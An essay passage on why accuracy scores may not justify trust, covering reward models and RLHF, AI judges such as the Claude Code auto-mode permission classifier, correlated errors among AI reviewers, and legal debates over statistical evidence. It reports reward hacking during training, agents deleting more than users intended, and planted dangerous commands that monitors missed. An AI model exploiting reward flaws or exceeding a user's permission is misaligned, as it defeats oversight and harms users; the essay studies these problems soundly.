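When Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot with each of 17 reward models, however, the reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not help, because their developers had built them from a different base model than the chatbot. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for strong results.

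In 2026, Shang and colleagues reported even less favourable results. They used 13 reward models to train each of four language models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when the measure of accuracy left out mistakes likely to be harmless.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On three benchmarks, the models' accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. The team used each model to train a copy of the same chatbot, and the reward rose steadily both times. One copy kept improving on tests of reasoning, coding and general helpfulness, while the other's performance collapsed.

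Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in why the reward models made their choices. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly chooses the kinder of two answers, but the reason it gives is that the answer has a bulleted list. Training on such choices could teach a chatbot to write more lists instead of being kinder. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct choices made by the reward model behind the collapse had reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for the other model.

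Counting a reward model's choice as correct only if its reason also matched a reference reason raised the correlation with training results from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. But this result comes from a small number of reward models, and the team had trained some of them to do well on this measure. Another AI system wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them.

Accuracy still matters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that reward models with near-chance accuracy (43% to 52%) made a language model worse than it was before training. But accuracy seems better for telling useless reward models from decent ones than for telling decent ones from excellent ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025)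 cites research in which a reward model's worst results predicted the trained chatbot's performance better than its average results did, as one would expect if training exploits the reward model's weak spots.

### When raters disagree

All of these experiments assume that each pair has a correct order. With human raters, the order counted as correct is the one a person chose, and another person might have chosen differently. If 70% of raters prefer answer A, no reward model can match more than 70% of their individual choices on that pair. An accuracy of 70% could therefore mean that the model predicts as well as possible given how much raters disagree, or that it often makes mistakes on pairs where they agree.

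This may partly explain why scores differ so much between benchmarks. Lai and colleagues found that strong AI models scored around 90% on RewardBench 2 but only between 60% and 70% on PPE-Preference, which uses people's preferences. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly around answers they could classify as right or wrong, partly because preferences are subjective.

Developers could instead count the majority's choice as correct, which would raise the ceiling to 100% but hide the disagreement. Suppose that when someone writes about a bereavement, 60% of raters prefer a sympathetic answer and 40% prefer practical advice. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the sympathetic answer 0.41 points ahead, whether 40% of raters consistently want advice or every rater is undecided and chooses sympathy 60% of the time. If the raters are undecided, the disagreement is noise and nobody loses much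 when the chatbot always offers sympathy. But if 40% of people consistently want advice, the chatbot never gives them the kind of answer they prefer.

Training can make a chatbot almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. Developers often keep the chatbot close to its starting point by reducing the reward with a penalty for KL divergence. If the chatbot starts by giving each kind of answer half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best trade-off between score and penalty is to offer sympathy 98% of the time. The minority then almost never gets the answer it wants, even though the reward model predicted the raters' preferences correctly.

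More comparisons would improve the estimate of the 60%, but they would not show whether the chatbot should follow the majority, vary its answers or ask people what they want. The comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. The majority might barely mind which answer they get, while the minority finds sympathy from a machine upsetting. Someone has to decide how to weigh these preferences, just as someone has to decide how bad a needless detention is.

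Raters can also agree and be wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually use human approval both to train the reward model and to evaluate the resulting chatbot, so the evaluation can miss the same failures as the training. If users tend to click thumbs-up when ChatGPT flatters them, a reward model that predicts their clicks perfectly will reward flattery, and testing it on more clicks will only confirm that it is accurate.

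### Limits, fresh data and checkable rewards

Developers know about these problems and can reply that accuracy on comparisons is only one part of a process with other safeguards. One safeguard is to limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point. In the invented-sources example, a chatbot that gave only flawed answers would have a KL divergence of log 200, or 5.3, from it. A limit of 0.2 would keep the share of flawed answers below 10%.

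The limit also holds back real improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in true quality. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

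gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With K at 0.2, the gain can't exceed 0.63 standard deviations. Raising K to 5.3 would allow a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations, given enough data. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The penalty reduced the damage by limiting the search, but it didn't improve true quality at any given distance from the starting point.

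Aouad and colleagues' formula gives developers a principled way to set the limit, which should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once data is the constraint, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 would need about a trillion. In their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality followed the predicted curve closely. The curve kept its shape even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. But the experiments used another reward model as the ground truth, so they don't show that the same rule holds for people who consistently disagree.

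Another safeguard is to collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a shift towards treating this as a regular part of training. It can work well against rare flaws. In the example, 87% of the answers would cite invented sources after best-of-400 sampling. The same reward model's accuracy would fall from 99% to about 77% on random pairs of these answers, and the new comparisons would provide training data on its mistakes.

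Retraining works only if the raters notice the invented sources. If they don't, or if they prefer the same answers the reward model scores highly, retraining will strengthen the mistake. It may also be unstable, because the reward model's scores are a kind of performative prediction: they change the answers it will score next. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work showing that repeated rounds of training can themselves make a model's alignment collapse.

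Other methods try to make the scores harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes ways to penalise answers whose scores are least trustworthy. Developers can also combine several reward models. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray*, this makes scores more robust but leaves some blind spots. If all the models learned from the same raters, they may well share those blind spots.

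Whatever safeguards developers use, they need a way to see whether quality is still rising. *Rufus-Air* regularly checked scores on prompts not used in training, but the scores came from the same reward model. That kind of check can reveal that a chatbot does well only on familiar prompts, but detecting a flaw that the reward model overrates takes a separate measure, such as ratings from people who know the subject or tests with known answers.

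The most promising response is to replace the reward model with something developers can check directly, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The reward then no longer depends on raters' tastes, but Shang and colleagues note that such rewards are usually imperfect stand-ins too. A correct maths answer can rest on faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies models that work with more than text, better rewards and larger models both reduced the exploitation of flaws in the reward. The lowest rate of exploitation, in a model with 32 billion parameters, was still 11.9%.

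Training on a reward can also fail when every check is correct. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting a second requirement. When they gave half the reward for following only one instruction, and one was much easier than the other at the outset, the model could learn only the easier one. It could learn both if they rewarded it only for following both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at first, both reward schemes tended to work.

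Checkable rewards come closest to restoring the link between accuracy and good results when the check covers everything the developer wants, as it nearly does when a program only has to sort a list correctly. No such check covers what a user wants when asking how to tell a friend bad news, so developers still have to rely on people's judgments or on a model of those judgments.

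## AI judges: when agreement with people licenses trust

When no program can check an answer, developers often have another AI system judge it. They usually defend this by showing that the judge agreed with people on a sample of cases, and infer that it can replace human review on the rest. This is an argument from accuracy that treats people's verdicts as the correct answers, including any that are wrong.

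### How developers validate a judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on AI judges, explains that they are appealing because human ratings are expensive and laborious, and conventional programs that grade open-ended answers are extremely hard to write. Developers now use AI judges to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026).

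Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the standard way to validate a judge:

1. Developers collect a sample of outputs and ask several people to rate each one.
2. They combine the ratings of each output into a single "gold label", for example by majority vote.
3. The AI judge rates the same outputs.
4. If its ratings match the gold labels often enough, the judge takes over from the people.

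A common standard for trusting an AI judge is that it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical advice, uses the language model GPT-4.1 to grade answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

That standard is reasonable, but graders with equal rates of agreement can make different kinds of mistake. Suppose each doctor misgrades a tenth of the answers through haste, while the AI judge misgrades a tenth because it always passes long answers that contain an error. Asking more doctors would cancel out most of their mistakes, but asking the AI judge again would not remove its bias towards long answers.

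An agreement rate also applies only to one version of a judge, and sometimes only to one run. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that AI judges often give the same output different scores when asked again, and that in the worst cases these scores are almost arbitrary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* warns readers not to compare its scores directly with those in older reports, partly because its graders have changed. Even so, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

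### An AI judge that replaces the user's approval

The AI company Anthropic sells a programming tool, Claude Code, in which an agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. The tool used to ask users to approve these actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode an AI judge decides whether risky kinds of action may go ahead.

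Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The judge, itself a Claude model, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. A fast first pass flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first one flagged. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the judge. Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions:

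| Test set | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Judge wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Judge missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Judge missed 5.7% |

The 52 real faults came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In a typical fault, a user vaguely asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and it deletes shared copies of the code as well as the user's own. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

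Before changing the default, Anthropic also compared the judge with 1,053 paid professional testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers worked through a coding session and approved commands as they went. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

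AI judges also help companies evaluate new models before release. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main test for misaligned behaviour, describes 2,300 sessions in which one model puts the new model into simulated scenarios and another scores its behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Anthropic cites this audit in its system card (a public safety report) for Mythos 5.1, which did slightly worse on it than an earlier model.

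### Rare faults

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, so a judge that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more surprising version of this point in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are sound and a judge rejects 5% of all answers at random. The judge is right 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) and reports the correct failure rate, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are sound.

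Anthropic avoided this trap by reporting misses and false alarms separately. What they imply in use depends on the base rate. If 1 in 1,000 actions that reach the judge is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions:

- The judge blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and lets 17 through.
- It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

Only about 17% of the judge's blocks would be correct. That is tolerable here, because a blocked agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user. An approval lowers the chance that an action is dangerous from 0.1% to about 0.017%. But if the convenience of auto mode led people to run ten times as many actions, 170 dangerous ones would get through, more than the 100 that would get through with no judge and the original number of actions.

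Rare faults also make the miss rate hard to measure. At the same base rate, a random sample of 10,000 actions would contain about ten dangerous ones. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a judge catches all n faults in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/n. A judge would therefore have to catch all of about 300 faults to show that it misses fewer than 1%, and people would have to read some 300,000 actions to find that many faults. Anthropic's figure of 17% came from only 52 faults, so it is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%.

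Tests on real conversations also contain few examples of the rarest faults, because each kind of fault appears at roughly its natural frequency. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had the model write new final replies to real conversations and labelled the replies automatically. In *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI describes the results as imperfect estimates of how often problems would occur.

Testers can invent faults instead, but invented faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Anthropic's judge missed 5.7% of the invented data leaks, 11% of the commands planted in the study with testers and 17% of the real faults. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The judge therefore has no single miss rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges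 that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Reviewers who miss the same things

A natural remedy is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. But if the second reviewer misses half of what the first one misses, 5% will get past both. The second reviewer's overall miss rate can still be 10% if it catches nearly everything the first one caught, so testing each reviewer separately against human labels would give the same results in both cases.

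Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of this overlap called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For two reviewers who each catch 90% of faults, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If both miss the same 5% of faults, they both catch 85%, so c_obs is 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 and k is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. k would be 0 if their errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

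The researchers then had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation arises because better models both resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

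Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

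These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree on them more often than random guessers. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the test will count this as a shared error. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and Goel and colleagues say they have shown a correlation between similarity and scores, not causation. But a developer who relies on two AI reviewers needs their errors to be unrelated, and neither study gives a reason to assume they are.

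*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's safety reports, raises this worry about a real release. Most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the report's verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods warrant, but not that the model is unsafe.

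People and AI judges can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's study, the judge missed 116 of the planted commands. The testers caught six of these, but would have caught about 16 if human and AI misses had been unrelated. Requiring both the judge and a tester to approve each command would therefore have reduced misses only from 116 to 110.

### When nobody has the right answers

Validation also needs correct labels, which are scarcest for the newest models, and those models may be better than any available judge. A judge that is worse than the models it compares can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84% of the yes-or-no questions on a test correctly. Models A and B are both right on all of those questions and some others, for totals of 88% and 92%. If testers use the judge's answers as the key, each model loses marks where it is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 96%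 and B scores 92%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever every model is right wherever the judge is. Real models don't fully meet that condition, but when the researchers used a model that was 79% accurate to grade ten leading models, the ranking was still badly out of order.

Statisticians can correct a biased judge with a small number of expert labels. They average the judge's scores over a large set of answers, use the answers that experts have also labelled to estimate how far the judge is off on average, and subtract the difference. Dorner and colleagues work out how much expert labour this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, each expert label becomes worth at most

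1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. When the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model gives correct answers, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the limit is two. A thousand expert labels plus an unlimited supply of AI verdicts are then worth at most 2,000 expert labels. The reason is that correcting the judge means finding out how often it is wrong. If it is wrong as often as the model, that takes roughly as much labelling as counting the model's failures directly.

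In the main experiments, using an AI judge reduced the number of expert labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Halving the cost of expert labels is still useful, and the limit loosens when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 20. The result concerns estimates of a model's average score, so a judge that finds individual faults for someone to fix can be useful even if it can't be used to estimate the overall fault rate.

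When researchers don't have enough experts to label everything, they sometimes use AI to label the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges doing this in its code-quality test, where human experts scored 15 of the 54 software directories and a model that the researchers had calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the paper's agreement figures therefore measure how well one model agrees with another. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, prefers human evaluators for open-ended tasks but notes that adding newer models would require the same experts to return.

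For some questions, more experts wouldn't help because several ratings are defensible. Guerdan and colleagues show that the standard procedure, which selects the AI judge that agrees most with people, can then select the wrong one. Suppose people think 40 out of 100 comments could reasonably be rated either toxic or not toxic, and call them "not toxic" when they have to choose. One judge also accepts both ratings for these comments but chooses "toxic" when it has to pick one. Another rates all 40 as clearly not toxic. If both judges rate the other 60 as people do, the first agrees with people's choices on 60% of the comments and the second on 100%. The standard procedure would therefore select the second judge, even for a website whose policy is to hide anything people could reasonably call toxic, where the first would be the right choice.

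*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* recommends asking people and AI judges to mark every rating they consider reasonable. The final version tests this method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new one.

### How good are the people?

The case for AI judges, like Meehl's case for formulas, rests mostly on comparison with people, and human reviewers often set a low standard. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. The judge's performance didn't change with session length. Many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

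The study does not show that the judge is better than a careful person. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. According to Anthropic's earlier article, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm.

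AI systems can also help people review instead of replacing them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to write criticisms of computer code. When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes by a language model, evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". They sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a model reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

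The person contributed something in those teams, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study would have added almost nothing to the AI judge. One likely reason is that a person working with a critic confirms or dismisses a particular problem, while a person answering permission requests has to notice problems unprompted, repeatedly throughout the day. What people review may matter too. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A company with limited human attention would probably do better to have people review plans and reported faults than every command.

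### What else could license trust

When an AI judge gives only a verdict of "pass" or "fail", the only reason to trust it is its past agreement with people. A judge can do better by giving a reason that someone can check. If it reports that a program crashes when a list is empty, a programmer can run the program on an empty list, and the judge's past accuracy no longer matters. *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys systems that reach their verdicts through explicit checks of this kind.

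Checkable reasons are much better support for an AI judge's objections than for its approvals. If the judge reports only that it found nothing wrong, the programmer has nothing to run. The judge can list the tests it performed, and another program can confirm that it performed them, but a fault that none of the tests covers will still get through. Approvals are also the verdicts people are most tempted to accept without reading the work.

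A second check adds most when it doesn't rely on another language model's opinion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues for using deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, alongside the AI judge. Language models tend to favor plausible-looking code, but a compilation check rejects any program that doesn't compile, however plausible it looks. Such checks cover only what someone thought to write down, so they can't replace the judge on questions of quality.

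When both reviewers must be AI systems, developers can look for a pair that make different mistakes, and the second doesn't have to be more accurate than the first. Goel and colleagues found such differences useful in training. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker models that had already learned the task. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%, and it rose more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. For judging, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of each combination of judge and model against correct labels. Developers have to test both reviewers on the same faults to find out which ones both miss.

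They also have to keep testing. Rereading a random sample of approved work reveals little when faults are rare. In the earlier example, 1,000 approved actions would contain 0.17 dangerous ones on average. They can get a usable miss rate much faster by planting known faults among the ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its testers, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

The remaining protection is to limit the damage a wrong approval can do. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the judge, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Missing 17 dangerous actions in 100,000 is tolerable if each takes someone an hour to repair, but if one could delete a hospital's patient records, a person with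 time to read the command should decide.

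## Why a high probability may not be enough to condemn one person

When an AI judge wrongly blocks a command, a programmer loses a few minutes, but a court that wrongly convicts someone can take years of that person's life, even when the evidence made guilt very likely. Premise 6 of the argument from accuracy is that a score is adequate ground for treating this person in this way. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a high probability can be adequate ground for a verdict, mostly using imaginary cases that involve no software.

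### The prison yard and the blue bus

A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The other prisoner knew nothing of the plan and could not have stopped it, but nobody can tell which one he was. Prosecutors pick one of the hundred, Alex, and charge him. The chance that he is guilty is 99%, but most people who write about the case think a court should not convict him.

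Now suppose that only one prisoner attacked the guard, and that a witness who is right 85% of the time in such conditions identifies Alex. Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, compares this witness with a version of the yard that has 95 attackers. The witness's testimony seems to be enough for a conviction and the headcount does not, although the headcount makes guilt more likely. Courts would convict one innocent person if they convicted all hundred prisoners in the original yard, and about 15 if they convicted a hundred people in separate cases, each on the word of such a witness.

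The same puzzle arises in civil cases, where the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which lawyers often explain as "more likely than not". *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a hypothetical case in which a bus causes harm in an area where the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. Courts typically won't hold the company liable on that fact alone, but they will if a witness says the bus belonged to the company, even if she is right only 70% of the time.

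The puzzle goes back to a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), though later writers added the percentages. The plaintiff blamed a bus company but could not identify the bus. Adams (2023) explains in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* that the trial court found the evidence too weak to put before a jury, and that the Massachusetts Supreme Court agreed.

The headcount and the market share are bare statistical evidence. The witness's testimony is individualized evidence, meaning evidence that people think bears on this particular person or event. Enoch and colleagues warn that the label "individualized" only renames the problem, because the headcount is also evidence about Alex. Bolinger points out that testimony relies on generalizations too. If a witness describes a tall man with a limp, her description counts against a tall defendant with a limp only because few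 other people fit it.

### Wells's experiments

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share the lawyers' reluctance. His participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit in which a Mrs Prob blames the Blue Bus Company for killing her dog. Two bus companies use the road, and she is colour-blind, so she could not tell whose bus it was. One group read that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic. Another read that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident, and that his log was right 80% of the time.

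Both groups put the chance that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80% on average. Although jurors in the first group understood the statistics, only 8.2% of them found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second group.

Wells suggested that jurors want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's entry was probably wrong, but the traffic figures are still correct. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé reproduced the effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999), but their results did not support Wells's explanation. The results better supported the idea that jurors side with the company when they can easily imagine that the other company's bus was responsible, though this explained only part of the difference.

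Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, reports that participants in earlier research accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a human witness's. A preference for human testimony therefore does not fully explain the reluctance to assign blame on probability alone. In later experiments by Hal Arkes and colleagues (2012), participants who thought it unfair to blame the company without proof that its bus hit the dog tended to rule in the company's favour, so moral views seem to play some part.

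These were mock trials about money, and they don't show how people would judge Alex. Together with what courts do, they still give any explanation several facts to account for:

- People treat the two kinds of evidence differently even when they think the probabilities are equal.
- The difference mostly disappears when the statistics reach 99.9%, according to a 1996 study that Ross cites in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*.
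- Courts accept statistics that support other evidence. A company's market share can strengthen a witness's testimony even if it can't win the case alone.
- Courts have convicted people on a DNA match alone, although experts can only give the probability of a chance match.
- Courts have let statistics decide some civil cases about dangerous drugs and asbestos.

### A causal link

In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to the fact they are supposed to prove. If a blue bus hits a pedestrian, its colour helps cause the witness to say "blue", but the accident does not cause the bus company's market share. Thomson thought that without such a link, even a correct verdict is a matter of luck, which is unjust to the defendant.

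Thomson's account explains the bus case well but has more trouble with the prison yard. If Alex attacked the guard, he is one of the 99 attackers in the headcount, so his guilt helped cause the evidence against him. Thomson's defenders can reply that this is the wrong kind of causal link, because the headcount is equally strong evidence against every prisoner. But then the objection to relying on the headcount is that it doesn't single Alex out, and causation no longer explains why that matters.

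### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues start with a lottery. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets and haven't heard the result. You almost certainly lost, but most people would say you don't know it. Now suppose you had a one-in-a-thousand chance, then read the winning numbers in a newspaper and saw that yours wasn't among them. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won might again be one in a million, but this time you do know that you lost.

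They suggest that the difference is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you most probably would not have held it had it been false. Suppose you believe that your lottery ticket lost. If you believe this because you read the results in the newspaper, your belief is sensitive, since the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won, and you would have believed it. A belief based only on the odds is not sensitive, because the odds would have been the same if you had won.

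A verdict based on the witness to the bus accident is sensitive in the same way. If the bus had belonged to another company, she probably would not have blamed Blue Bus, and the court would not have found it liable. But Blue Bus's market share would still have been 70%, so a verdict based on market share would have been the same. If Alex was one of the 99 who attacked the guard in the yard, only 98 would have attacked had he stood aside. A court willing to convict on 99 would almost certainly have convicted on 98 too.

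Enoch and colleagues then ask why a court should care about standards such as sensitivity. They invite readers to choose a legal system for their children to live under. One convicts only on evidence that meets such a standard, while the other ignores these standards but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, because even if knowledge has some legal value, it should never outweigh accuracy.

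Their own reason for distrusting bare statistics is practical, and they adapt it from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. John is outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If courts convict people on that percentage, they will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. A camera that records people climbing the fence does give him a reason. John can then think "if I pay, they won't punish me", and the court can later think "had he paid, we would not have punished him", which is the sensitivity condition. In a later article, *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher propose that whether courts admit statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence.

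The incentive argument works only if people can foresee the statistics. A prisoner who doesn't know that 98 others are about to attack can't reason as John does. Ross also notes in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that relying on statistics could create a different incentive, to keep proof of innocence. John could save his receipt, and a bus company could track its fleet. But it seems unfair to send an honest man to prison because he lost a receipt.

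Adams makes the more basic objection that convicting an innocent Alex on the headcount would wrong Alex, whatever it did to other people's incentives. Adams argues that a state that puts someone on trial owes that person security, which means guarding against wrongful harm across the various ways things could have gone. An innocent defendant's own complaint would be closer to this than to an argument about deterrence.

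Sensitivity has its own difficulty with honest mistakes. Ross thinks a court arguably does the right thing when it believes several convincing witnesses who all identify the same man, even if they are all wrong. But a false verdict is never sensitive, because the court reached it even though it was false.

### Mistakes that need an explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith avoids this problem with what he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if it would take a special explanation for the claim to be false despite that evidence. If a witness says a bus was blue and it turns out to be red, there must be an explanation. Perhaps the light was poor, or she lied. But if all we know is that 70% of the buses are blue, a red one needs no special explanation. Likewise, if Alex was the prisoner who stood aside, that needs no special explanation, because one of them had to be.

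Normic support doesn't simply increase with probability, so a witness who is 85% reliable can provide it when a headcount showing that 99% of a group are guilty does not. A verdict can have normic support and still be false. Several honest witnesses may all be mistaken, for example, but the court is still entitled to believe them because such an error would take a lot of explaining.

DNA evidence is the most troublesome counterexample. Two unrelated people occasionally share a DNA profile by chance, and that coincidence needs no special explanation. Smith therefore accepts that a DNA match alone doesn't provide normic support. The philosopher Marcello Di Bello worries that the same reasoning would rule out fingerprints, which can also match the wrong person in well-understood ways. Enoch and colleagues add that Smith may have replaced one puzzle with another, because it is unclear why some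 mistakes call for an explanation and others don't.

### Knowledge and relevant alternatives

Another common view is that a court should not punish Alex because it does not know that he is guilty. Requiring knowledge seems too strict for civil courts, which find people liable on the balance of probabilities. The philosopher Sarah Moss replies that people can know probabilities. A juror might not know that the company is liable but still know that it is more than 50% likely to be liable. To know this, the juror needs more than evidence that makes liability probable. The juror must also be able to rule out certain ways of being wrong.

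Georgi Gardiner builds a theory of legal proof on a similar idea. In her theory, a court has to rule out every relevant alternative, meaning every possibility of error that it can't properly ignore. A higher standard of proof makes more possibilities relevant. The headcount doesn't rule out the clearly relevant possibility that Alex stood aside, and the market share doesn't rule out that another company's bus was responsible. A witness's testimony that she saw Alex attack the guard does rule out that he stood aside, unless the court has reason to take seriously the possibility that she was mistaken.

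This depends on a good account of which possibilities a court may ignore. The court can't just ignore the least likely ones. The witness is wrong 15% of the time and the headcount would be wrong about only one prisoner in a hundred, so a court following that rule would ignore the chance of error in the headcount first.

Ross's Monopoly Bus case further challenges these views. A bus causes an accident on a route where one company runs the only regular service, and camera records show that just 1 in 10,000 buses in the area is privately owned. The evidence doesn't rule out a private bus, is insensitive, and gives no normic support. Ross nevertheless thinks a court could fairly hold the company liable, which fits the finding that mock jurors lose most of their reluctance to find a defendant liable when the probability is 99.9%.

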